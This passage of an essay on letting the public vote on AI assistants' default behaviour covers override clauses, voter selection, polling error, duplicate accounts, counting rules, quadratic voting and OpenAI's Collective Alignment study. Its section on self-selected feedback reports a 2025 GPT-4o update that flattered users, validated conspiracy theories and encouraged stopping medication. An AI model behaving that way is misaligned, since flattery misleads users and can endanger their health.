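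High turnout is a poor test of whether voters represent everyone else, because voters choose whether to take part. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook vote results* quoted a user who argued that 650,000 votes were far more than a pollster would need. A random sample of about 800 people does give a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, but Facebook's voters were not a random sample, and even 300 million of them could have differed from the users who did not vote.

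On the Democracy Levels, Facebook had something like L4's automatic trigger, but its results were only advisory, so each vote was in practice an L1 consultation. Facebook also kept control of the rules. Its promise to hold votes lasted only until it proposed to end them, and a vote that missed the threshold could not stop that. A developer that wants voters to believe the arrangement will last should promise not to abolish or weaken it unless they agree in a vote with a threshold they can realistically meet.

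### The case for a binding vote

Supporters of binding votes appeal first to legitimacy. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) starts from the democratic principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. It warns of "participation-washing", where an organisation invites people to take part but gives them no real power. An advisory vote is open to that charge whenever the developer ignores the result.

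The usual reply is that a company is not a state, and that people who dislike one assistant can adjust it or use another. Ovadya and colleagues agree that individuals should ideally make most choices for themselves. They see a stronger case for sharing power when a decision affects third parties, when people cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort. The dose question meets these conditions only in part, since an adult who wants more than the leaflet's figure can ask for it. A change to a model that many people depend on emotionally, one of their examples, meets them much better.

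A binding vote also gives people a better reason to take part. In 2009 the Los Angeles Times estimated that a Facebook user would need an hour to work out how the old and new documents differed. Few people will spend an hour on a decision that the company can ignore. Facebook's figures can't show how much this mattered, because people had other reasons not to vote. Julius Harper, who had helped organise the 2009 protests, thought the company had advertised the vote poorly, and Schaeffer, at the Oxford Internet Institute, made a similar complaint about the June 2012 vote. Facebook sent a billion emails about the vote that December, but turnout was still only 0.07%. A developer should expect most people to ignore even a binding vote, particularly one on a minor default.

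The Facebook record better supports the argument from commercial interest. Among other things, the December 2012 changes let the company combine users' data with data from Instagram, which it had recently bought. Talking Points Memo expected this to allow more targeted advertising. Because the vote was only advisory, it did not stop the changes. A chatbot developer may face a similar conflict if flattery keeps subscribers but most voters want less of it.

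Some critics object that a company serves society best by earning profits for its shareholders. Ovadya and colleagues answer that this holds only if the company bears the costs it imposes on others, which generally requires government action. A more practical objection is that a binding vote restrains commercial interest only on the questions the developer agrees to ask, so the developer can keep its most profitable decisions off the ballot, as Facebook did with its products.

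### The case against, and some replies

Voters cannot see every fact that bears on safety. For example, a developer might learn of a way to turn answers that give only a dose into advice on self-harm, and publishing the method would teach it to others. This is a good reason for the developer to keep some power to refuse the result of a vote, but a weaker reason to let it judge its own secret evidence, because an outside reviewer could examine that evidence in confidence and confirm that it supports the refusal.

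Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, would reverse the usual safety exemption. They think public comment and hearings may be enough for low-risk uses of AI, but want binding joint decisions for high-risk ones, with veto rights and access to appeals. They argue that experts in charge tend to seek other people's knowledge only through symbolic consultation. Under their proposal, engineers, academic researchers and industry would share power with elected representatives, civil society, affected communities and international partners, without a mass ballot. They have not tested the arrangement, and they concede that it offers few ways to compel a powerful company to comply. Still, it counters the claim that the developer alone must decide safety questions, since people with and without the relevant expertise can share a binding decision.

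Legal duties are a clearer obstacle, and Mushkani and colleagues accept that legal accountability may limit participation in fields such as healthcare. But a conflict with one country's law justifies refusing the result only in that country. Schrage went further in June 2012, writing that Facebook's growing relationship with regulators had created "a new layer of accountability" since 2009. Regulators can punish a company that breaks the law, but they do not usually ask its users which of two lawful policies they prefer.

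A binding result also gives an organised group more to gain by capturing the vote. In Facebook's June 2012 vote, 171,317 people, only 0.02% of its users, would have been a majority of those who voted. A high turnout threshold prevents this by making almost every result advisory, including those of honest votes. A better defence is to control who votes, through identity checks or a random sample. An advisory vote doesn't remove the danger of capture, because it leaves the final decision to a company with its own interests.

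The hardest objection concerns people who are affected but have no vote. A nurse who never uses Assistant 5 may have to treat someone who misread its answer. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone affected as a stakeholder and suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent people who do not take part. They also propose that a council of citizens, advised by experts, could decide how much weight each group should have. This would take more time and money, and someone would have to choose the council. The same objection applies when the developer's executives decide, since the nurse has no vote over them either.

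For a default such as the dose rule, these objections justify care over who votes and a narrow power to refuse the result, but they do not justify leaving the developer free to ignore it. A binding vote with no override would suit only harmless choices, such as whether the assistant should correct spelling without being asked. A developer that doubts its own voting process could limit how long the result binds, since Ovadya and colleagues allow for decisions that bind for two years or until some condition is met.

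### Writing the override clause

A loosely worded override clause can make the developer's promise to follow the result meaningless. If the developer of Assistant 5 may refuse the result "for safety reasons", it can probably find such a reason. It should list its grounds for refusal before voting opens and make each one narrow enough for an outsider to check. A clause for the dose vote might read as follows.

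"We will train Assistant 5 on the winning option unless our Safety Review Board finds that one of these grounds applies:

- The law of a country where we offer the chat app forbids the option. We will then depart from the result in that country only.
- A version of the assistant that follows the option gives more than 40 dangerous answers in our set of 10,000 test conversations. Assistant 4 gives 20.
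- The outside auditor finds enough invalid ballots to have changed the winner.

The Board will publish its decision, its reasons and the evidence by 12 March 2027. If it publishes nothing by then, the result stands. The Board may reopen the matter until 20 June, but only because of test results it did not have in March.

The second ground requires a count above 40 so that the developer cannot use a slightly unlucky test as an excuse. If the winning option were no more dangerous than the behaviour of Assistant 4, chance alone would almost never push the count from 20 to above 40. The developer should also run this test on all four options before the vote and remove any that fail. This takes little effort, because it can put each rule in a system prompt. Cost, bad publicity and low turnout are not on the list. If the developer cares about any of these, it has to deal with them before voting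 opens, by changing the options or stating a minimum number of votes.

The clause also has to name who decides. "The company" is too vague, because nobody has to put their name to the refusal. Board members should not answer to the people responsible for the product's revenue, and at least one should come from outside the company and have access to the confidential evidence.

The board should explain in writing how the evidence relates to one of the listed grounds; citing "a number of factors" would not be enough. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the board can describe the kind of harm and the size of the effect, and its outside member can state whether the withheld evidence supports the decision.

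The deadline of 12 March falls after the vote closes on 1 March and before the training plan becomes final on 15 March. Without a deadline, the developer could leave the result pending until it was too late to train on it. The later window is needed because some problems appear only in the trained model, but it closes before the release on 1 July.

The developer must also say what happens after an override. Keeping the behaviour of Assistant 4, the seemingly cautious fallback, would give the developer a reason to find a problem with A, because that behaviour is option B, which it wanted all along. It would do better to promise the most popular remaining option that passes the same tests, or a new vote if there is none. It should also promise not to change any part of the clause between the opening of the vote and the release.

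## Choosing the voters and counting the votes

The override clause for the dose vote relies on an auditor to identify invalid ballots. The auditor can do this only if the developer has already said who may vote and how the ballots will determine the winner. Both choices can change the outcome even when everyone acts honestly, so the developer should include them in the announcement, along with the question and the grounds for refusal.

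### Who each electorate leaves out

The most obvious electorate is everyone who uses the model. Users know what its answers are like, and the developer can show them a ballot inside the app. But this electorate leaves out other people the model affects, like the nurse who has to treat someone who misread Assistant 5's answer. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, where they designed a system for collecting public reports of trouble with AI products. They considered accepting reports from users only, from users and their friends and family, or from anyone the product affects, such as patients whose doctors use it. In one of their sample reports, someone writes that a model has been telling their partner for two weeks that the partner is a "chosen one". The person who filed that report might not get a ballot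 if only users could vote on how the model should respond to delusions.

Limiting a vote to paying users makes fake accounts expensive, and subscribers have a financial stake in the product. But it excludes most users. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026, according to eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026), so a vote of subscribers would leave out roughly 17 of every 18 users, probably including most of those who can't afford a subscription. A subscriber-only vote makes sense for a feature that only subscribers can use, but not for a default that applies to everyone.

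A random sample of the public gives every adult the same chance of an invitation, including people who have never opened a chatbot, and nobody can get in by organising. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* describes advocates' argument that such "mini-publics", if large and diverse, can represent the public at large and pool its knowledge. But the sample leaves out almost everybody, including people with a strong reason to vote. Many of those drawn will have little experience of the model, so the developer has to show them sample answers and give them time to think.

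The last option is to ask the community that a decision affects most. *Inclusive.AI*, by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, supports this with the case of Be My AI, a service that uses a GPT model to describe pictures to blind people. Blind users protested when it would not describe pictures containing human faces. ChatGPT users as a whole, most of them sighted, might well have voted to keep that restriction to protect privacy, while blind users would probably have voted to lift it. But a vote of blind users would have left out the people in the pictures. Somebody also has to decide who belongs to the community, and a developer could choose the group most likely to agree with it.

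For an ordinary default, a random sample of voters is the best-justified choice, because neither the developer nor a campaign can choose who is in it. When a mistake would mostly harm one group, the developer could hold a second vote within that group and require an option to win both votes.

### What polls and panels can show

Jessica Dai, lead author of the reporting proposal, returned to these difficulties in *Who is the public?* (2026), after running a small conference on public feedback at Berkeley. She considers users, people whom researchers recruit for studies and polls, and people who report something on their own initiative, and finds problems with each group as a stand-in for the public.

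Records of real conversations show what users do, but not why they asked or what happened afterwards. Researchers who recruit participants can ask about both, but the setting is less natural and they have to find willing people. Dai notes that a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that the researchers at her conference were unsure how this affects who takes part.

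Published studies show how uneven a recruited group can be. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), which recruited through the online panel Prolific, 897 of the 960 participants already used generative AI. A developer using such a panel would hear from very few non-users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected chat histories from paid volunteers in four countries. Men made up 77% of the volunteers in India and 76% in Pakistan, while women were a majority in Brazil. The researchers warn that their results do not describe any of the four countries as a whole.

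Dai still thinks polls are useful for coarse judgments, though she would trust them to only one significant figure. By that standard, the 54% to 46% result of Altman's poll would be a tie at 50%. A large gap can remain visible after such rounding. She cites polling in which AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A developer that asked only its users whether to add a powerful new capability would therefore be polling people who view AI more favorably than the public does.

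Feedback from people who come forward on their own is better for finding problems than for measuring opinion. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained online that it had started flattering them. It had also validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that the flattery affected users of every kind and was easy to show in a funny or alarming post. Complaints about a fault that harmed only a few people and was less entertaining to post about might never have spread. The complaints about GPT-4o were good evidence that the model flattered people, but they could not show how much criticism most users wanted instead.

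### The margin of error

A pollster can answer that question with surprisingly few people if chance alone decides who they are. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share choosing an option and n is the number of people in the sample. For 1,000 people and a share of 50%, the calculation is:

1. p(1 − p) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
2. 0.25 / 1,000 = 0.00025
3. √0.00025 = 0.0158
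4. 1.96 × 0.0158 = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points

If exactly half the public favours an option, about 95 of every 100 random samples of 1,000 people will put its support between 46.9% and 53.1%, a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. The size of the population hardly matters, so 1,000 people are enough for this margin whether the population is a single city or 900 million users. Halving the margin takes 4,000 people. In a two-way vote, the margin on the lead is twice as large, because a person who switches sides changes both totals. A 52% to 48% split in a sample of 1,000 is therefore too close to show which option the public prefers. The developer should say in advance what it will do with such a result, for example draw a larger sample or keep the current behaviour.

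None of this applies to an open poll, where people choose whether to take part, as they did in Facebook's votes. Suppose 900 million users are evenly divided over a proposal. Opponents are angrier, so three in 1,000 of them vote, compared with one in 1,000 supporters. The poll collects 450,000 votes in favour and 1,350,000 against, which puts support at 25%. The formula would give a margin of error of 0.06 points, although true support is 50%, which is 25 points higher than the poll's result.

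A random sample can go wrong in the same way if most of the people invited don't reply. If 20,000 people are invited at random and only 1,000 answer, those 1,000 are self-selected. Pollsters reduce this bias by paying people, sending reminders and giving more weight to groups that replied less often. But weighting by age can't correct the result if angry people are more likely to reply, so the developer should publish the response rate beside the result.

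### Duplicate and automated accounts

In an open vote, one person can also vote many times by creating accounts that each look like a separate voter, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If B leads C by 5,100 votes to 4,900, someone with 201 extra accounts can reverse the result. A language model makes this easier because it can give each account its own plausible comments and history.

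Each way of checking voters has a drawback. Email addresses are free, so requiring one stops almost nobody from voting more than once. A phone number costs a little, but some people have several and others share one with their family. Requiring a payment card brings back the problem of who can afford to vote. Government identity documents work much better, but requiring them excludes people without papers and creates a list of names that somebody has to protect. If the list also contains the ballots, a leak could expose what people think about suicide, religion or politics.

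Allen and colleagues think that identity checks conflict with privacy and that the existing technical remedies are imperfect. They also note that an identity system could help distinguish people from AI programs, and that Altman co-founded one, now called World. World scans people's irises to check that nobody registers twice. If OpenAI required World for a vote, Altman, as OpenAI's chief executive, would have an interest in both the vote and the identity check.

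A developer can reduce the privacy cost by dividing the work between two organisations, with a technique called a blind signature.

1. The voter's device generates a long random number and disguises it mathematically.
2. A registrar checks the voter's identity, notes that this person has received a ballot, and signs the disguised number.
3. The device removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
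4. The voter sends the number, the signature and the ballot to the organisation that counts the votes. It accepts each number only once.

The registrar then knows who received a ballot but not how they voted, and the counting organisation knows the reverse. An auditor should still check the ballot count against the register, because a dishonest registrar could sign extra numbers. The method also cannot stop people from selling their ballots.

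Selecting voters at random itself provides some protection, since an attacker cannot volunteer a thousand fake people. This works only if the developer draws from a list of people, such as a population register. If it draws from its list of accounts, someone with five accounts has five chances of being selected.

### Four ways to count the same ballots

OpenAI's withdrawn update raises a question that suits a public vote, namely how Assistant 5 should comment on a draft, such as a cover letter or a short story, when the user has not asked for criticism.

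- A. Praise only.
- B. Praise with brief criticism.
- C. Full criticism.

Suppose 100 people rank these options as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

Plurality counts only first choices. A has 40, C has 35 and B has 25, so A wins. Voters make only one mark, anyone can check the count, and the largest group of committed supporters gets its first choice. But 60 of the 100 voters put A last, and they lose because they split their first choices between B and C.

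Instant run-off prevents that kind of split. If no option has more than half the first choices, the counter drops the option with the fewest and transfers each of its ballots to that voter's next choice. Here B has the fewest, with 25, so the counter drops it. All 25 ballots transfer to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The winner has a majority over the last rival, and ranking a second choice can never hurt a voter's first choice.

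Supporters of B have good reason to complain, since 65 voters preferred B to C. Supporters of A also did badly by voting honestly. If eight of them had put B first, the first count would have been A 32, B 33 and C 35. A would have been eliminated, and B would have beaten C by 65 to 35, a result that all 40 supporters of A would have preferred to a win for C.

A Borda count gives each option points according to its position on each ballot. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0.

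- A: 40 × 2 = 80
- B: (25 × 2) + (40 × 1) + (35 × 1) = 125
- C: (35 × 2) + (25 × 1) = 95

B wins because nobody puts it last. The rule uses each voter's full ranking and favours options that most people can accept, which is attractive when all users will get the same default. But whoever writes the ballot can tilt the result. Suppose the developer adds option D, full criticism with a mark out of ten, and every voter ranks it just below C. A first place now earns 3 points, and the totals become A 120, B 190, C 195 and D 95. C wins, although no voter has changed their ranking of A, B and C.

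Head-to-head comparison takes each pair of options and asks which one more voters rank higher.

- B against A: 35 + 25 = 60 voters prefer B, and 40 prefer A.
- B against C: 40 + 25 = 65 voters prefer B, and 35 prefer C.
- C against A: 35 + 25 = 60 voters prefer C, and 40 prefer A.

B beats both rivals, so no majority would vote to replace it with either of them. Adding D would not change this, because B would still beat C by 65 to 35. But the method sometimes produces no winner. If the 35 supporters of C ranked A second instead of B, A would beat B by 75 to 25, B would beat C by 65 to 35, and C would beat A by 60 to 40. The rules need a fallback for such cases, such as ignoring the narrowest of the three majorities. Here that is C's win over A, so A would win.

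Head-to-head comparison, with a published fallback, is the best of the four rules for choosing the default. Users who want pure praise or a harsh review can ask for it, so the default mainly has to be tolerable for people who never ask. Supporters of plurality can object that B had only 25 first choices and that a compromise may please nobody very much, but this objection is weaker because users can change the setting.

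A developer that chose its rule after seeing these 100 ballots could make any of the three options win. It should name the rule before the vote and publish the full rankings afterwards, so others can recount them. With only two options, as in Altman's poll, all four rules agree. The Qwen poll offered several sizes, but a poll on X records only one choice from each voter, so nobody could recount it under another rule.

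### Tokens and delegates

Some online communities give certain members more voting power than others. Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, manage shared money and software through votes recorded on a blockchain. Most use token-weighted voting, in which a member with 100 tokens has 100 times the voting power of a member with one. Supporters argue that people with more at stake should have more say. Bittensor, a network for decentralised AI, already uses this method to govern parts of its network and distribute rewards. But people can usually buy tokens, and Allen and colleagues report wide agreement that token-weighted voting favours the wealthy. If a chatbot developer gave out tokens according to spending, only paying users could vote, and the biggest customers would have the most say.

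Quadratic voting reduces the advantage of people who hold many tokens. One vote for an option costs 1 token, two votes cost 4 and three cost 9, so voting power grows with the square root of the tokens a person spends. Suppose 20 people have 16 tokens each and 80 people have 1 token each. The 20 hold 320 of the 400 tokens and would have 80% of the power in a token-weighted vote. Under quadratic voting, if everyone spends all their tokens on one option, the 20 have 4 votes each and the 80 have 1 each, so a fifth of the voters still have half of the 160 votes.

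The rule also lets people show how strongly they feel. If 60 people each spend 1 token on praise only and 40 people each spend 4 on full criticism, full criticism wins by 80 votes to 60. Whether the minority should win is debatable, but it has at least given up tokens it could have used elsewhere. Spending shows how much people care only when the tokens cover several questions, because on a ballot with one question people have no reason to save any.

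Duplicate accounts are especially dangerous under this rule. A person who spends 16 tokens from one account gets 4 votes, but spending 1 token from each of 16 accounts gives that person 16 votes. In a token-weighted vote, splitting the tokens across accounts would not add any votes.

Delegation addresses a different problem, low turnout. A member assigns their vote to someone they trust, and in many systems can take it back at any time. In a vote on medicine answers, a patient might choose a pharmacist or a patients' group. In DAOs, though, delegation has tended to concentrate power among people who were already prominent and wealthy. Low turnout has let small minorities take control, and Allen and colleagues add that votes can be bought. Most DAOs publish how each member voted, so a buyer can check that the seller voted as agreed. Some have begun to offer secret ballots, but votes are harder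 to keep secret when they have different weights. If one member holds 7,013 tokens and the total for an option rises by exactly 7,013, everyone knows how that member voted.

Some DAOs also use conviction voting, in which a member's voting power grows the longer they have held their tokens. This rewards commitment but makes it hard to change course quickly. It would suit a slow decision about a model's general character better than an urgent correction to its medical answers.

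### The Inclusive.AI experiment

In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025) tried two of these methods in a vote on how a model should describe political videos. They recruited 114 American adults online and paid them $30 each. OpenAI supported the work with a grant. The participants used Inclusive.AI, a platform that combines discussion with voting. They started with GPT-4's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. They told a chatbot whether they found it useful and what they would change, discussed it in a group, and then had 48 hours to vote on the model's next update.

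The ballot offered four options: keep the current model, provide more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or analyse the speakers' emotions. The platform randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the vote. Two versions used quadratic voting, and two used weighted voting, in which people divided their tokens among the options and each token counted in full. For each method, participants in one group had equal numbers of tokens. In the other group, 20% of the participants held 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters.

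The table shows what share of their tokens participants put on each option, on average. The rows add up to less than 100%, perhaps because some people left tokens unspent.

| Voting method and tokens | People | Keep current model | More specific facts | User feedback | Speakers' emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 29 | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 30 | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
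| Weighted, equal | 27 | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 28 | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

More specific facts came first every time, which suggests that people wanted them whatever the voting rule. Sharma and colleagues conclude that voting methods significantly influenced outcomes, but their averages offer little support for that. The lead for specific facts shrank to 2 points in the quadratic group with unequal tokens, but with only 30 people and wide differences between them, chance could easily produce such a change. The averages also count each participant equally, so they do not show what the totals would be once the extra power of the people with most of the tokens was included.

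The evidence is better on how people felt about the process. Equal tokens raised ratings of political equality by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Participants were also less worried about an unexpected outcome when they had equal tokens or voted quadratically. But average satisfaction with the voting process was high in every group, from 3.9 to 4.2 out of 5, and highest in the quadratic group with unequal tokens. People may like a voting method without being able to tell whether it gave them much power.

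The choice of voters may have mattered more than the choice of method. Before the vote, Sharma and colleagues interviewed ten journalists and media professionals, who found the model's account accurate but lifeless because it missed the personal attacks and the drama. The wider group also mentioned emotion but cared more about facts, clarity and neutrality. A vote by media professionals might therefore have produced a different update.

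All 114 participants already used generative AI, about half were Democrats, and the reported age groups stop at 54, so the sample does not represent Americans in general. Sharma and colleagues also write that quadratic voting gave marginalised participants more influence than one person, one vote would have, but the experiment had no group that used one person, one vote for comparison.

In an earlier Inclusive.AI study, with people with disabilities and people from the Global South, different arrangements did produce different winners. Participants voted on how an image generator should portray people when the prompt is only "CEO" or "nurse". Sharma and colleagues found that participants rated quadratic voting with equal tokens as the most democratic arrangement. But in both studies each arrangement had its own voters, so a different winner could reflect different people rather than a different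 arrangement. To measure how much the voting rule affects the result, a developer should collect full rankings from everyone and count the same ballots in several ways.

Some of the 114 participants doubted whether any developer would carry out the result. Sharma and colleagues recommend government guidelines and later audits to make sure developers comply. They report no change to a model as a result of the vote.

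## Turning the result into a written rule

Under head-to-head comparison, option B, "Praise with brief criticism", won the vote on how Assistant 5 should comment on a draft. Those four words are not enough to train a model on, so someone on the developer's staff still has to decide how long "brief" is, whether the rule covers a eulogy as well as a cover letter, and what the assistant should do with a draft that has little to praise. The voters settled none of this, which gives whoever drafts the rule a good deal of power over what the vote means in practice.

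OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes how the company gathered the views of about 1,000 people, used them to draft changes to the Model Spec and decided which changes to accept. Staff had to infer general rules from people's reactions to particular answers, which is harder than writing up the winning option in a vote, but many of the problems they met would also arise after a vote.

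### What the participants did

The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third in the United States and the rest in places such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. They had to read English but could write in their own language. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, not the text of the Model Spec. OpenAI had chosen these prompts because people might reasonably want different answers to them. Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, a partial copy of the study, includes one of them, a request for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini with explicit language allowed.

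Every prompt came with four answers. One was from GPT-4o, and OpenAI generated the other three to cover a range of realistic opinions about how to respond. Participants ranked the four answers, explained their choices, scored a set of ready-made criteria and wrote their own.

The explanations are especially useful to someone drafting a rule. Two people may both rank a refusal last, one because she thinks adults should be able to read what they like and the other because he finds the refusal rude. The drafter would need a different rule to address her complaint, but only a politer refusal to address his. The criteria that participants wrote themselves also help, because they can show that someone wanted an answer other than the four being ranked, which the ranking alone cannot show.

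### The Model Spec Ranker

To find out where people disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same four answers according to the Spec. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. This one, called the Model Spec Ranker, received the Spec, the prompt and the answers. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average.

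Whether 80% agreement is high depends on the answers people had to rank. Suppose agreement means putting two answers in the same order, so that random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Four answers make six pairs. If one answer is so poor that everybody puts it last, everybody agrees on three of the six pairs, and only 60% agreement on the other three is enough to reach 80% overall.

The choice of prompts matters as much. Suppose people agree with the ranker 85% of the time on everyday subjects and 60% of the time on politics and sex. If a fifth of the prompts concern politics and sex, overall agreement is 80%. If three-fifths do, it falls to 70%, even though people's views are the same. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected shaped the feedback. The 80% therefore depends on this set of prompts and is a poor measure of how well the Spec suits the public.

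The breakdown by subject is more useful. GPT-5 Thinking graded each conversation's relevance to each section of the Spec from 1 to 5, and OpenAI calculated each section's agreement using only the conversations graded 5. People largely agreed with the Spec about expressing uncertainty, not overstepping, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around whether the model should be willing to write political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

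Each of these figures also depends on how the ranker read the Spec. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model should "generally" fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. One reader could take "generally" to allow a refusal whenever a view is offensive, and another only when the request is dangerous. They would then rank the same four answers differently, so an apparent disagreement between the public and the Spec might be a disagreement with GPT-5 Thinking's reading of it.

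OpenAI also notes that the ranker's earlier training included data about human preferences, which probably influenced its reading of the Spec. This could have inflated agreement, because the ranker may have favoured answers that people like regardless of what the Spec required. A developer using this method could check by having the same model rank the answers without seeing the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be weak evidence about the Spec. The developer could also use two rankers built on different models and have the staff who wrote the Spec rank a few hundred of the answers by hand.

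### Drafting by machine and by hand

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed rules. The first was almost entirely automatic.

1. A reasoning model studied the cases where participants and the ranker disagreed, along with the participants' explanations.
2. It proposed a change to the Spec that should bring the two closer together.
3. The ranker ranked the answers again, using the changed Spec.
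4. The system selected the proposals that increased agreement.

OpenAI ran this process in two ways. In one, the reasoning model received large batches of conversations, which could help it find broad patterns. In the other, it received one conversation at a time, which allowed closer attention to subtle points. The two methods produced many of the same proposals.

The automatic process can handle far more feedback than a person can, and OpenAI says it needs hundreds of thousands of rankings at this stage. But the process uses the same ranker, GPT-5 Thinking, both to find the problem and to test the solution, so a proposal can succeed by changing how the model orders the answers without expressing what the participants meant. Using the same conversations to suggest a rule and to test it would make this worse. A developer should keep some conversations out of the drafting and count a proposal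 as an improvement only if agreement also rises on those conversations.

In the second method, a researcher read the feedback as a whole and wrote the proposals. A reasoning model then checked whether the participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or did not address each proposal. The researcher noticed things that the automatic process missed. For example, the researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

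The check on the researcher's proposals is weaker than it may seem, because most people explain their reaction to one answer and have no reason to mention a general rule. Suppose 30 out of 100 explanations support a proposal, 5 contradict it and 65 don't address it. Then 86% of the explanations that address the proposal support it, but only 30% of all the explanations do. OpenAI concedes that turning comments on single conversations into a general rule is "not an exact science".

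For a few dozen proposals, the researcher's method is better, because a person can explain why a rule follows from what people wrote. The automatic process is more useful for finding patterns that a tired reader would miss. After a vote, a developer needs both methods less, since the ballot already names the winning behaviour. The developer could still use them to find out what voters had in mind when they chose it.

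### The internal review

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and divided them into clarifications, which make explicit a principle already in the Spec, and changes of principle. It also warned that it would be less likely to accept changes to the rules with the most authority. This is understandable, since many of those rules protect against serious harm. But public input could also matter most for those rules, because users can't switch them off.

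Reviewers weighed what the participants wanted against changes already under way, the company's safety policy and practical limits on what it could deploy. They also considered risks that would not show up in the data. A participant who ranks four answers to a political request sees one person asking for help with one letter, while a reviewer has to consider somebody making the same request a million times and whether the model can tell that person from an honest user.

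A review can properly consider these things, but OpenAI had not published a list of grounds for refusal beforehand, like the one in the override clause for Assistant 5, so it was free to decide how much each should count. Reviewers could also ask the people responsible for the Spec what a passage was supposed to mean, an advantage the drafting methods lacked.

### What OpenAI accepted and rejected

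Two summaries of the study, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe the same three decisions. OwnYourAI, which sells AI services, and LLMBase, which sells access to chatbots, were both restating OpenAI's announcement, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The Model Spec itself is a better check, and the last column of the table shows how each matter stood in the version that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October, two months after the study.

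| Proposed change | OpenAI's decision and reason | Model Spec of 27 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that the model may write political content for a general audience | Accepted as a clarification | Permitted, whichever politician, party or campaign the content concerns |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Rejected, because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale | Still prohibited |
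| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, because it needed more research and product work | Still prohibited outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts |

The accepted change reached the Spec. According to OwnYourAI, the earlier text allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The October version allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", with the same condition, and adds that the subject of the content makes no difference. The new wording is almost identical to the text OwnYourAI reported in August. OpenAI had promised the changes "soon", and this one was in place by 27 October.

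The revision removes an ambiguity in the old wording, under which somebody could have argued that a speech in favour of one named candidate was not "general". The new wording makes the speech's intended audience the test. In one of the October version's examples, a user asks for a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice in an election, and the right response is to write it. The rule belongs to the Spec's highest level of authority, which OpenAI now calls root. The study therefore influenced the wording of a rule that no user can override, though the principle behind the rule stayed the same.

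Participants who wanted the model to tailor political content did not get the rule changed. The Spec had banned targeted manipulation since at least February 2025, as the blogger thezvi's outline in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* shows, and the October version kept the ban. The assistant may not write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use economic anxiety to stir up young British adults against the government.

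The ban applies even when a man gives his age, mentions his two daughters and asks the assistant to argue him out of his choice of candidate. The assistant may give him relevant information and general arguments for the other side, but not persuasion tailored to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. This is a good reason to depart from what participants preferred, because the people at risk are mostly not the ones making the request, and participants could not see that risk by comparing four answers to a single prompt.

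OpenAI's reason for deferring erotica is less satisfying. OwnYourAI reports that a large share of participants supported allowing it for adults and that OpenAI already intended to do so. According to a note in the October version, many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first Model Spec came out in May 2024, and the company was still exploring how to provide one.

The safety concerns are real, particularly about children and sexual deepfakes. But "more research" has no deadline, and outsiders cannot check whether it is finished. OpenAI could have named the test that an age check would have to pass and a date for its next decision. This would have been fairly easy because the rule on erotica belongs to the Spec's system level, which lets OpenAI set different limits for different products and for users of different ages.

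### Tracing the other changes

OwnYourAI calls the political clarification "one of" the accepted changes, so there were probably others. Two more passages in the October version fit the study's findings. One is an instruction to respond carefully to indirect expressions of suicidal intent, such as a user saying that everyone might be better off if they went away for good. The other is an example in which the assistant agrees to criticise conversion therapy, with a note that the model may critique pseudoscientific practices.

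Either passage could have come from the study, but neither summary mentions them. OpenAI also revises the Spec in response to public criticism, problems its staff find in testing, changes in safety policy and new products. It could have added a passage on suicide without consulting anyone outside the company. To tell where a change came from, an outsider would need a list of changes giving the origin of each, with a separate entry for every proposal from the public. A developer keeps most of this information anyway, so publishing it would take little work.

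Even so, OpenAI was more open about this study than about its earlier pilots. After those, it said only that public input had informed some changes. This time it released the participants' responses as a dataset on Hugging Face, so other researchers can look for disagreements that its staff overlooked.

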